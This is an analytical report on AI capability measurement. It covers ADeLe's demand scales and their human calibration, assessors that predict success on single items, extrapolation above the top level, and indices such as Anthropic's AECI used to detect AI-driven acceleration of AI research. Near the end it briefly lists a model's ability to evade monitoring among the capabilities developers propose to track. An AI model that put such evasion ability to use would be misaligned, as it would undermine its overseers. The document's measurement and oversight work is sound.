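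The last column of the table below uses the published slopes and intercepts to convert level 4 on each rubric to a common scale, where each step really is tenfold. R² shows how well the line fits, and a value of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Dimension | Fitted base | R² | Level 4, converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 0.65 | 5.5 |
| Attention and scanning | 17 | 0.86 | 5.1 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 0.64 | 3.8 |
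| Knowledge | 5.1 | 0.77 | 3.6 |
| Learning and abstraction | 3.2 | 0.98 | 2.3 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | 0.57 | 1.9 |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | 0.43 | 1.8 |

In their discussion, Romero and colleagues round the base for comprehension to about 1, which would mean that higher levels were no harder for people. Going up two levels divides the share of people who succeed by about 1,000 for volume and by 2.6 for comprehension.

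If these figures are right, comparing unconverted abilities across dimensions can be badly misleading. For example, a system with an ability of 5 in comprehension and 2 in attention is stronger in attention, because those abilities convert to 2.0 and 2.6 on the common scale. Romero and colleagues conclude that current AI is further ahead of people in knowledge than in other dimensions. Their conversion does favour knowledge over comprehension, but it favours attention and volume even more.

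Comparisons within one dimension are safer. The conversion multiplies each ability by a constant and adds another, so systems stay in the same order and equal gaps stay equal. It doesn't preserve ratios: abilities of 2 and 4 in comprehension become 1.4 and 1.8, so the second system is no longer twice as able. Where the averages don't lie close to a line, as with comprehension, even the gaps are doubtful.

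However, the low bases may come from the human tests rather than the rubrics. Test-makers rarely include a question that only one pupil in a thousand can answer, because it is of little use for comparing pupils. If success rates run from 95% to 5%, they span only 1.3 levels on the common scale. A straight line from level 1 to level 4 on a rubric then can't rise by more than about 0.43 per level, so the highest possible base is 2.7.

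Guessing narrows the range further. All the ICAR and UK Biobank questions are multiple-choice. With five options, a fifth of the people who guess will be right, so the formula puts a question that everyone guesses at level 1.2, however demanding it is. Zhou and colleagues record guessing separately, but the bases come from success rates that include correct guesses.

Volume could have the opposite problem, because school and reasoning tests consist mostly of questions that take a few minutes. They cover only the lower volume levels, and a steep slope at those levels may not continue at higher ones. For modelling other minds, the line slopes downwards, which would mean more demanding items are easier for people. Romero and colleagues attribute this to the small number of examples at levels 3 and 4.

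They also describe the bases in places as if the bases applied to AI. For example, they say that long inputs are a steep barrier for transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. But the fits don't use any AI system's success on the questions. The bases describe language models' estimates of how people would do, and a system's own curve could be steep where the human one is flat.

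For now, the study is stronger evidence against assuming one base for every dimension than it is for any of the bases it reports. It leaves the order of the levels mostly intact, but it gives no good reason to treat a 4 on one dimension as equal to a 4 on another.

### Feet, metres and circularity

Using people to define the levels and then comparing machines with people on those levels can look circular. Romero and colleagues reply that the average length of a human foot could serve as a unit for measuring people's feet and then anything else.

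The reply is sound for machines. Defining level 3 by the share of people who succeed doesn't determine how many level-3 items a given system will solve. A system could even do better at level 4 than at level 2, and we would see this in its answers.

Some results about people as a group follow from the definition. With the √10 formula, half of all people succeed at level 0.8 on every dimension. If a study found an average human success rate of one half at level 0.8 in both logic and natural science, that would confirm the calibration without showing anything new about human ability in either area.

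Another difficulty with the foot analogy is that we can check length independently, by laying two foot-long rulers end to end against a two-foot plank, but nobody knows how to do the same with two levels of reasoning. The tenfold rule makes the steps equal in rarity, but they may not be equal in anything else.

Few people may be able to answer a question for reasons other than its difficulty. If eight people in the world know the name of a certain cat, one person in a billion can answer a question about it, and the rule of thumb puts the question at level 10, even though answering it requires no reasoning and almost no learning. The written rubrics therefore have to define what counts as a demand, and human success rates can only help with the spacing between levels.

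Mistakes in a unit do less harm when everyone uses the same unit. The French surveyors who defined the metre as a ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator got the distance slightly wrong, so the metre is a little short. This never mattered, because people compared lengths using copies of the same metre bar. ADeLe has 18 scales, and if the unit of each is wrong by a different amount, levels on different scales aren't comparable.

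### A population that stays put

A human reference does bring a population back, but it is a population of people, and releasing a new AI model doesn't change it. A system's estimated ability is therefore still non-populational in the sense that it doesn't depend on which other AI models exist.

The reference isn't completely fixed, since people gain schooling, grow older and forget. Romero and colleagues deal with this by asking about people alive in 2025. As long as later evaluators keep that date, the reference stays the same, just as IRT difficulties do once they are frozen. Better human data could still lead to new bases, which would change every system's converted abilities even if no system answered another question. A newer language model could have the same effect if evaluators used it to redo the estimates. AI would then affect the scale through those estimates, though not through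 how other systems perform.

The levels also depend on which people are counted. Children under five make up about 8% of the world's population, so by the 95% rule no written question could be at level 0. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that counting babies and people with cognitive decline makes "human level" easier for AI to reach than if it were compared only with healthy, educated adults. They suggest using the world population only to set the scale, then placing particular groups, such as PISA pupils, on it.

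### Other scales that refer to people

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 proposal by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, ranks a system among skilled adults. A "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th. The share of skilled adults who outperform the system falls from 50% to 10% and then to 1%, so the last step is tenfold, like a level in ADeLe. But percentiles require human results on every task, whereas ADeLe needs only a rating of the task. The top level, "superhuman", means outperforming everyone, so the scale can't distinguish between systems that have reached it.

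The OECD's AI Capability Indicators (2025) describe five levels for each of nine areas, such as language and vision, with human-equivalent ability at the top. Experts judge which level current AI has reached. Assessing another system doesn't change the level descriptions. But nothing establishes that the steps between levels are equal, so the indicators are safest to read as ordinal scales.

*A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems as a percentage, where 100% stands for the breadth and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten areas worth ten points each, and GPT-4 scored 27%. A system with 54% would have twice as many points, but a point for mathematics equals a point for memory only because the researchers chose equal weights. Because each area is limited to ten points, extraordinary mathematics can't make up for a poor memory.

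These three scales use people as a standard outside the group of AI systems. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab instead entered human groups into the statistical method behind ECI as if they were models, using their published benchmark scores. On the original scale, where GPT-5 has a capability of 2.81, average humans came out at 0.55, skilled generalists at 1.54, domain experts at 2.54 and top performers at 4.53.

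These numbers are based on very few results, mostly two to four per group. The skilled generalists' score on a hard mathematics benchmark came from one computer science PhD student, and the top performers' score came from one three-time olympiad gold medallist.

To get a sensible order, the lab also had to leave out eight of the 38 benchmarks, mainly common-sense tests that people find easy. With all 38 included, average humans ranked above domain experts. Researchers had tested the average humans mostly on common-sense questions, which AI systems had long found hard, so their correct answers raised their estimated ability a lot. When the lab filled in some of the missing scores with its own guesses, most of the expert groups moved back above the average humans, but the average humans still ranked too high.

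In this version, the difficulties come mostly from the results of AI systems, so human results don't fix the scale. If a new generation of models did well on common-sense questions, the fit would lower the difficulty of those benchmarks. The estimated capability of the average human would then tend to fall, even though no person had taken another test.

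## Do abilities estimated from one system predict its results on new tasks?

A scale can be carefully defined and still be of little use, as with the number of odours, which hardly affected the rats' success. The main test is whether measurements of a system predict its results on items it hasn't attempted. A benchmark score is a poor basis for such predictions. Zhou and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 79.8% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Someone who knows only that average has to predict the same chance of success on the easiest problem as on the hardest.

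The new items also need to differ from the old ones. Burden and colleagues' measurement layout misidentified one agent's abilities but still predicted its results almost perfectly, because the new items resembled those used to fit the layout.

### How to score a prediction

An *assessor* is a model that predicts whether a given system will succeed on a given item, usually as a percentage chance. Researchers judge it by how well it ranks items and how accurate its percentages are.

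AUROC measures how well the assessor ranks items. It is the chance that the assessor gives a randomly chosen success a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Suppose the assessor predicts 90%, 70% and 40% for three items the system solves, and 60% and 20% for two it fails. Of the six pairs of one solved and one failed item, the assessor ranks all but the 40% and 60% pair correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average.

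Calibration error measures how far the predicted chances of success are from the actual success rates. The evaluator sorts the predictions into ten bands (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and compares the average prediction in each band with the system's success rate on those items. The error is the average gap, weighted by the number of items in each band. If the system solves 85% of 600 items with an average prediction of 90%, and 40% of 400 items with an average prediction of 30%, the error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

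An assessor can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, if it predicted the system's average success rate for every item, its calibration error on similar items would be close to zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

Luck also limits how high AUROC can go. If a system has an 80% chance of success on half the items and a 20% chance on the rest, even an assessor that predicted these chances exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.80. The limit depends on the mix of items, so AUROCs from different item sets aren't directly comparable.

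### ADeLe's predictions for new items, tasks and benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate assessor for each of their 15 language models. Each assessor is a *random forest*, a collection of decision trees. A tree sorts items into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the demand level for logical reasoning is above 3. Its prediction for a new item is the model's success rate on the training items in the same group. The forest averages the trees' predictions. Its only inputs are an item's 18 demand levels and its unguessability, not its text.

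In the easiest test, the researchers split the items into ten parts and predicted each part after training on the other nine. In a harder test, they held out whole tasks, such as predicting the products of a chemical reaction. In the hardest, they held out whole benchmarks.

They compared the ratings with two assessors that work from the text. One is a random forest that uses the average of the question's *word embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other is Llama-3.1-8B, which they trained further to predict success from the full question.

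| What the assessor uses | AUROC on new items | On new tasks | On new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 ratings | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| Average word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Full text, with a fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |

The top row comes from the supplement to the *Nature* version and the other two from the preprint, whose figures for the ratings are nearly identical to the supplement's. Two captions in the supplement swap the labels for new tasks and new benchmarks, but the preprint's tables confirm the order used here. All the averages give more weight to models that solved more items. Unweighted, the ratings average 0.825 on new items and 0.742 on new benchmarks.

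The fine-tuned Llama predicts results on new items as well as the ratings do, but training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor, while training the random forest took four seconds on a laptop chip. The ratings predict better on unfamiliar material. They are also better calibrated, with an average error of about 0.04 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.12 for the fine-tuned Llama.

The embeddings scored 0.480, worse than guessing, perhaps partly because the test leaves out a whole benchmark from training. An assessor that has learned nothing that applies to the new benchmark will tend to predict the average success rate of its training items. Leaving out an easy benchmark lowers that average, so easy benchmarks would get slightly lower predictions than hard ones. The fine-tuned Llama is therefore the more informative comparison.

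In the calibration plots, the predictions based on the ratings give GPT-4o a more than 90% chance of success on 5,615 of the 16,108 items. The predictions are well calibrated on new items, so GPT-4o should have solved about 95% of those 5,615, compared with 71% of all items. Someone who wanted reliable answers could give GPT-4o that third of the questions and send the rest to another model or a person.

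GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models, and this didn't depend on the fact that it also rated the items. It was still the most predictable when Zhou and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3's ratings instead, with an AUROC of 0.876 on new items.

Reasoning models were harder to predict on new benchmarks. The AUROC for GPT-4o fell from 0.882 on new items to 0.826 on new benchmarks, while for OpenAI's o1 it fell from 0.853 to 0.710. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the 20 benchmarks cover too few combinations of demands and include too few items hard enough to challenge strong models. If they are right, more varied and harder items would improve the predictions. Until then, o1's 0.710 is a more realistic guide to how well current models can be predicted than the average of 0.747.

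Even the version of o1 in the study is from December 2024, more than a year before the *Nature* article, which Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research* dates to April 2026. It solved 84% of the items, and models released in 2026 probably fail fewer, which leaves an assessor with fewer failures to learn from. How well the ratings predict those models' results is an open question.

### Do the abilities themselves predict anything?

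The random forests learn directly from the item ratings and the system's successes and failures, without using the ability profiles. Their results show that the ratings capture much of what makes an item hard for a system, but they don't show that 18 ability scores summarize the system well.

In principle, comparing a system's abilities with an item's demands should be enough to predict its result. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system whose four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item whose demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail because its second ability is 2 and the item demands 4, so the comparison both predicts and explains the failure.

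Their formula for combining the chances of meeting each demand, mentioned earlier, tests this idea on all 18 scales without any training:

S = [ (σ(a₁ − d₁)^r + … + σ(a₁₈ − d₁₈)^r + g^r) / 19 ]^(1/r)

Each a is an ability, each d is the matching demand, σ is the logistic curve with a slope of 1, and g is the chance of a lucky guess. Setting r to 1 gives the ordinary average, and letting it approach 0 gives the geometric mean. Between these, an r of 0.25 predicted best, with an average AUROC of 0.757.

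Suppose a system has an ability of 4 on every scale, and an open question (g = 0) demands level 5 in quantitative reasoning and nothing else. The 17 scales with no demand each give σ(4) = 0.982, which becomes 0.9955 when raised to the power 0.25. Quantitative reasoning gives σ(−1) = 0.269, which becomes 0.720. The total is 17 × 0.9955 + 0.720 = 17.64. Dividing by 19 gives 0.929, and raising that to the fourth power gives a prediction of 74%.

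This prediction is far too high if quantitative reasoning is essential to the question, because the system's chance of meeting that demand is only 27%. If the demand were level 2, the prediction would rise only to 79%, because the 17 irrelevant scales dilute the effect of the relevant one.

The format of the question has a surprisingly large effect on the prediction. With ten answer options, g is 0.1 and the prediction for the level-5 question rises from 74% to 84%, which is higher than the prediction for the open question at level 2. The prediction for an open question can't exceed 81%, even for a system with unlimited abilities, because the zero for guessing still counts in the average. These problems help explain the formula's average calibration error of 0.106, about ten times that of the random forests on new items. They also suggest that part of its AUROC comes from unguessability,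 which isn't an ability.

AUROC compares items for one system at a time, so it is a weak test of a profile's shape. A system's real profile might rank the items hardly better than a flat one. A sharper test would be to predict each system's results from another system's profile and measure how much worse the predictions become.

Zhou and colleagues report the formula's results only on the full item set, which they also used to estimate the abilities. Overfitting should be slight, since 18 numbers summarise more than 16,000 answers, but the formula wasn't tested on new tasks. The figures of 0.811 and 0.747 therefore support the ratings, but the evidence that abilities predict results on new tasks is much less direct.

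Logistic regression learns a weight for each of the 19 ratings and adds them up. It reached 0.801 on new items, which shows how much the formula loses by treating all the demands alike. The random forest can also learn how demands combine, which raised the figure to 0.838. A better formula might recover some of that difference, for example by multiplying the chances of meeting each essential demand, as a measurement layout can.

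### One assessor for all fifteen models

If other systems' results contained useful information, an assessor trained on many systems' results should predict better than one trained on a single system's. Zhou and colleagues tested this by training one random forest on the results of all 15 models, with each model's identity as an extra input.

| Training data | AUROC on new items | On new tasks | On new benchmarks |
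|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's own results | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| All 15 models' results | 0.838 | 0.812 | 0.735 |

The pooled assessor had fifteen times as much data as the one using only the system's own answers, but it predicted results on new items and tasks no better, and results on new benchmarks slightly worse. It was also somewhat less well calibrated. This is the study's strongest evidence that a system's own answers can be enough to predict its results.

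In the test on new items, however, each separate assessor already had about 14,500 of its own model's answers to learn from, and pooling should help more when answers are scarce. Giving all systems the same slope did improve predictions on METR's 228 tasks. Zhou and colleagues also describe related work in which Pacchiardi and colleagues trained assessors on information shared across several models, so that each model had to answer fewer items.

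The pooled assessor also left out other systems' results on the item being predicted, which are the most useful information those systems can provide. If fourteen models fail a question that looks easy, the question may contain a trap or the answer key may be wrong. IRT uses such results, but the random forest had only the ratings. An item that no system has attempted has no results to use.

### How many of the ratings are needed?

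Zhou and colleagues trained further assessors on smaller sets of ratings.

| Ratings used | AUROC on new items | On new tasks | On new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| 11 broader dimensions | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
| The six most important | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
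| One general difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

On new items, an assessor given only ratings of how unusual, how long and how guessable each item is achieves about 70% of the improvement over guessing that it achieves with all the ratings. None of these three ratings measures knowledge or reasoning. Zhou and colleagues conclude that such extraneous features affect many benchmarks, which therefore partly measure something other than what their makers claim.

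The three ratings may also help an assessor recognise which benchmark an item comes from, since a benchmark's questions often share a format and a length. That would explain why these ratings do so much worse on new benchmarks. Removing them from the full set makes predictions only slightly worse, so the other 16 ratings must contain much of the same information.

The six most important ratings are knowing what one knows, unguessability, formal sciences, learning and abstraction, logical reasoning, and identifying relevant information. Assessors that use only these six predict results on new benchmarks almost as well as assessors that use all 19. The comparison slightly overstates how well the six predict, because the researchers chose them after measuring each rating's importance in the assessors that used all 19. Even so, the predictions don't establish that a system has 18 distinct abilities,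 because about half a dozen would explain most of the predictive success.

One reason to keep the other ratings is that different ones matter for different models. Logical reasoning ranks second in importance for the Llama models but isn't in the top ten for the small DeepSeek models, for which natural science ranks fourth. That fits the earlier finding that these small models reason well but lack knowledge. A rating can also seem unimportant because few items test it, which may be why modelling other minds ranks last.

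The single general rating, GPT-4o's direct judgment of each item's difficulty, still predicts results surprisingly well on unfamiliar material. All 19 ratings together beat it by 0.109 on new items but by only 0.048 on new benchmarks. For the two largest DeepSeek models in the study, the single rating predicted results on new benchmarks slightly better than the 19 did. The random forests were trained on only 20 benchmarks, so they may have picked up combinations of ratings that don't carry over to other benchmarks.

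The 18 dimensions therefore have a clearer advantage for explaining results than for predicting them on new benchmarks. A general difficulty rating can indicate that a system will probably fail, but not whether the cause is missing knowledge or poor reasoning.

### What other systems' results can add

Some useful predictions, such as how well a larger model will do before anyone has tested it, need a population of models. A *scaling law* predicts performance from a model's size or the computation used to train it, but the relation differs between families of models.

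*Observational scaling laws*, which Ruan and colleagues proposed in 2024, deal with this by using results from many families. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* explains the method. The researchers took 77 models' scores on seven benchmarks and reduced them to three numbers per model, which accounted for 96.7% of the variation. These three numbers serve as the model's capabilities. An S-curve then connects them to the score on another task:

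score ≈ σ(β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + β₃s₃ + α)

Within a family of models, each capability changes linearly with the logarithm of training computation. Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to weaker models and used them to predict the scores of stronger ones more accurately than laws based on computation or size alone did. Finding this trend requires results from more than one system.

*Quantifying construct validity* objects that this method treats all variation in scores as capability, including variation caused by quirks of a benchmark's wording. Its *structured capabilities model* gives each benchmark a separate error term and lets a model's capabilities depend on its size. The test used 4,395 models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles and language tasks. Each subtask was held out in turn, and five capabilities were estimated from the other 18. The relationship between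 these capabilities and scores on the held-out subtask was fitted on the lowest-scoring 80% of models, then used to predict the scores of the top 20%.

The average squared error, on a transformed scale similar to log-odds, was 3.56 for predictions from size alone, 1.47 for the observational method and 1.16 for the structured model. Capabilities estimated from a population therefore predicted results on a new subtask much better than size did. The structured model's advantage over the observational method is less certain. It did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the average improvement wasn't statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single subtask on reasoning about sequences of events.

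The thesis also claims that the structured model removes a dominant factor that mostly reflected model size. One factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation in an ordinary factor model, while the two largest factors in the structured model accounted for 41% and 36%. However, a version that used the same transformed scores without the size term gave 41% and 37%, so the change seems to come from replacing straight lines with S-curves rather than from including size.

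These errors can't be compared with ADeLe's AUROCs because the methods predict different things. The structured model predicts a strong model's average score on a subtask on which thousands of weaker models have already been tested. ADeLe's assessors predict success on single items, including items from benchmarks they weren't trained on.

Teams led by Polo and by Kipnis have also used IRT with populations of models to shorten benchmarks. However, the results for Scales++ suggest that item ratings can shorten them about as much without other models' answers.

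## What do these scales show about progress, and what happens above their top level?

A 2026 analysis plotted ADeLe profiles by release date for 21 language models, including the 15 that Zhou and colleagues first tested, and found steady improvement in nearly every ability. In every group of abilities, at least one model scored above level 5, although ADeLe has no items above that level.

### Twenty-one models by release date

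The analysts merged the 18 dimensions into ten groups using the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to lower values (abilities of 6 and 3 give 4, while the ordinary average is 4.5). For each group, they selected every model that scored at least as high as all models released by its own release date. They then fitted a straight line to these models' scores over time.

The line fitted well for every group except attention and scanning, and the analysts saw no plateau. Because the volume scale is logarithmic, a straight line on it means that task length grows exponentially, as in METR's results. The two methods agree less well on the lengths themselves. An ability above 5 for volume implies tasks of more than 16 hours, while METR's horizon for OpenAI's o3, a leading model of 2025, was under two hours. The tasks are very different, since ADeLe's are questions with written answers.

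A good straight-line fit is weak evidence that the pace was constant. The analysts judged the lines by their fit and by eye, and they acknowledge that a straight line can't reveal a change of pace. Using only record-holding models also adds some upward drift, because a record can never fall. If ten equally able models were released in turn and their scores differed only by chance, the best score so far would still tend to rise.

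To compare the models with people, the analysts used 183 questions from TIMSS, the international school test, and the success rates of 13- to 14-year-olds on those questions. They imagined a pupil who solves every question that at least 20% of real pupils solved and fails all the others, then calculated this pupil's ADeLe profile. They treat the profile as roughly that of a pupil in the top fifth. The leading models exceeded this profile between mid-2023 and mid-2024 in all seven groups where the comparison was possible.

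The invented pupil is probably too strong, which makes this result safer. That pupil solves every question that 20% of pupils solve. If pupils follow the Rasch model and their abilities have a standard deviation of 1, a pupil who outperforms 80% of the others would solve only about 31% of those questions.

The analysis covers only text and includes no Claude models, and the models it tested had no external tools. Adding missing models could only raise the best score at any date, so the lines may be too low. It would also make the lines steeper if the missing models with the best scores came out late in the period, or flatter if they came out early.

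Models improve over time both because they get larger and because their training gets better. Zhou and colleagues also looked at size alone, and found that ability grows less between the two largest models of a family than between smaller ones. Knowledge depended mainly on size, while reasoning, abstraction and understanding other minds gained more from long chains of thought. The shrinking gains from size are therefore compatible with steady progress over the years. The gains also depend on how much the models differ in size, since a fourfold increase should add less ability than an eightfold one.

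### Above level 5

The analysts say that ADeLe's scales don't saturate, because they describe how hard items are instead of how many a system solves. The scales could indeed be extended to level 6 or level 12. But the items stop at level 5, so if a system solves nearly all of them, its results give little evidence about where it would start to fail.

Suppose a system solves 95% of the items at each level from 1 to 5. The fitted curve falls to 50% at about level 10.1. As in the earlier example of a system that solved 80% at every level, it falls that far only because of the assumed failure at level 20.

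| Success at every level from 1 to 5 | Level of the assumed zero | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 9.4 |
| 95% | 20 | 10.1 |
| 99% | 20 | 10.9 |
| 95% | 10 | 6.7 |
| 95% | 30 | 13.4 |

Cutting the system's failures from 10% to 1% raises its estimated ability by 1.5 levels. Moving the level at which it is assumed to score zero from 20 to 10 lowers the estimate by 3.4 levels. If the system had a perfect score, its answers would constrain the estimate even less, because any very steep curve that drops somewhere between levels 5 and 20 would fit both the answers and the assumed zero.

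Errors in the test also matter more here. If 5% of the items at each level had a wrong answer key, a system that never made a mistake would score 95% throughout and get an estimated ability of 10.1. The measured gap between two very strong systems could then come mostly from how often each happened to match a wrong key.

More moderate values also need care. Here are two systems whose results lie exactly on curves with a midpoint of 7.

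| Steepness of the curve | Success at level 3 | At level 4 | At level 5 | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 95% | 88% | 7 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 82% | 73% | 7 |

An ability of 7 implies that the system solves well over half of the level-5 items, and that it would succeed half the time at level 7 if its curve kept its shape. The level-7 estimate isn't based on results at that level, and the rubrics don't describe a level-7 task, since their top level is an open-ended "5+". By the tenfold rule, about one person in a million could do such a task, but the rule doesn't specify what the task would be. The success rate at level 5 is more useful to report because it involves no extrapolation.

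Because the top level is open-ended, raters have to give level 5 to every very hard item, however hard. The success rate at that level therefore depends on how many extremely hard items the test includes. Measures of ability are meant to be independent of the mix of items, but they lose some of that independence at the top of the scale.

New items above level 5 would replace the extrapolation with results. If the system that scores 95% on levels 1 to 5 went on to solve 60% of a new set at level 6 and 20% at level 7, its ability would be estimated at about 6.2 instead of 10.1. Such a correction would affect strong recent models much more than old ones, so the straight trend lines could bend downwards at their recent end. If the system instead solved nearly everything at levels 6 and 7, its estimated ability would stay high, but would still depend on extrapolation from level 8 upwards.

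Someone would first have to describe levels 6 and 7 and find raters who can tell them apart. The supplement to the 2026 *Nature* version still describes version 1.0 of both the items and the rubrics.

### An index that looks for acceleration

Developers already use a populational capability scale to judge whether AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) introduced the AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a warning sign if automating research caused it. The company uses the index mainly to rule this out, because AI can't be accelerating capabilities much if capabilities in general haven't accelerated.

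Anthropic fitted the index jointly to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. It then kept only its own models that had set a new record, and took each one's best score across all thinking and effort settings. It fitted one straight line to the scores up to a chosen model and another to the scores from that model onwards, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. It repeated this with each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the chosen model.

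The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the break. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post on the results, gives the slopes behind two of these ratios.

| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Opus 4.6 was the last record-holder before Mythos Preview, so the slope after that break depends heavily on a single new model. Anthropic says the new model's error bars are large because few benchmarks are hard enough to place it precisely. ADeLe has a similar problem at level 5, but the error bars show the uncertainty, while an extrapolated ADeLe ability of 7 looks as firm as an ability of 4. METR has had similar trouble with its tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues wrote in the full title of their November update that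 capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Anthropic worried most about the index's choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could raise or lower Mythos Preview's score. It tested this by leaving out families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it appeared. The direction of the bend stayed the same, but its size varied a lot.

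The slope alone doesn't show what caused it, but Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking the cause wasn't AI. First, through interviews with the staff involved, it traced the gains to human research. Second, only weaker models could have helped build Mythos Preview, so the bend doesn't measure what Mythos Preview itself will contribute. Third, staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the pace of research, partly because testing ideas still takes computing power. Fourth, when Anthropic followed up early reports of major discoveries by the model, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed. Anthropic says it can't publish the details of the interviews, which are the most direct evidence.

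Claude Opus 4.7, a later model, was only about a point above the trend from before Mythos Preview, which weakens the case for a lasting change.

By the autumn, METR had reviewed Anthropic's internal data. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that progress on the AECI had sped up 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of calculation gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR thought that AI might account for about 80% of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

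The data also fit other explanations. dprkay redrew METR's chart (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) and found that a one-off jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, matched it quite well. In a comment on METR's findings, the blogger nostalgebraist (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, begun in 2024) points out that OpenAI's models had a similar twofold speed-up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's later speed-up could then come from the same change in training methods, made a year later. METR itself cautions that Anthropic's past growth was comparatively slow, which would make any later speed look more impressive.

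These disagreements affect decisions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### A measure that never runs out of hard questions

Pretraining loss is an older measure of progress. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. This measure is non-populational because calculating it takes only one model and a fixed body of text. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that loss has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

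In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's loss curve and proposed that developers agree not to go below certain losses until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's curve too, but argued that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit because it misses everything a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists some of Kaplan's figures.

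| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text almost equally well, but their index scores differ by 15.5 points. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) also had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) points out that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

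That conclusion depends only on the order of the two models, not on the 12 points between them, so changing the AECI's units wouldn't affect it. Changing the benchmarks might, because GPT-4.5 could score higher than o3 on an index made mostly of factual questions, where performance depends more on pretraining.

Kaplan also warns that developers could make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a playful example: a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, and it would predict ordinary text badly. Although a model's loss doesn't depend on other systems' results, each company measures it with its own code, so only the slopes of the curves are comparable between companies.

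Kaplan would track loss alongside overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing three measures that don't require a capability scale: how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

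### Which claims about speed survive a change of scale

The ratio of two slopes on an index like the AECI doesn't depend on the index's arbitrary unit and zero point. If every score doubles and then rises by 100, both slopes double and their ratio stays the same. Epoch AI likewise says that the slope of its own index in points a year means nothing by itself, but that a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress.

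This fails if a refit stretches one part of the scale more than another. Suppose the best scores in four successive years are 140, 145, 150 and 160, so the yearly gain doubles in the last year. If new results lower the estimated difficulty of the hardest benchmarks and the last score falls to 155, the acceleration disappears, though the models stay in the same order.

The rate of change estimated from a capability scale can shift substantially even when the ranking of models barely changes. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used a scale fitted to benchmark results to estimate how fast AI prices fall when quality is held constant. The main estimate was 0.73 log points a year, a fall of about 52%. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly affected the ranking (the agreement was 0.998), but it moved the yearly rate by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of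 the original figure.

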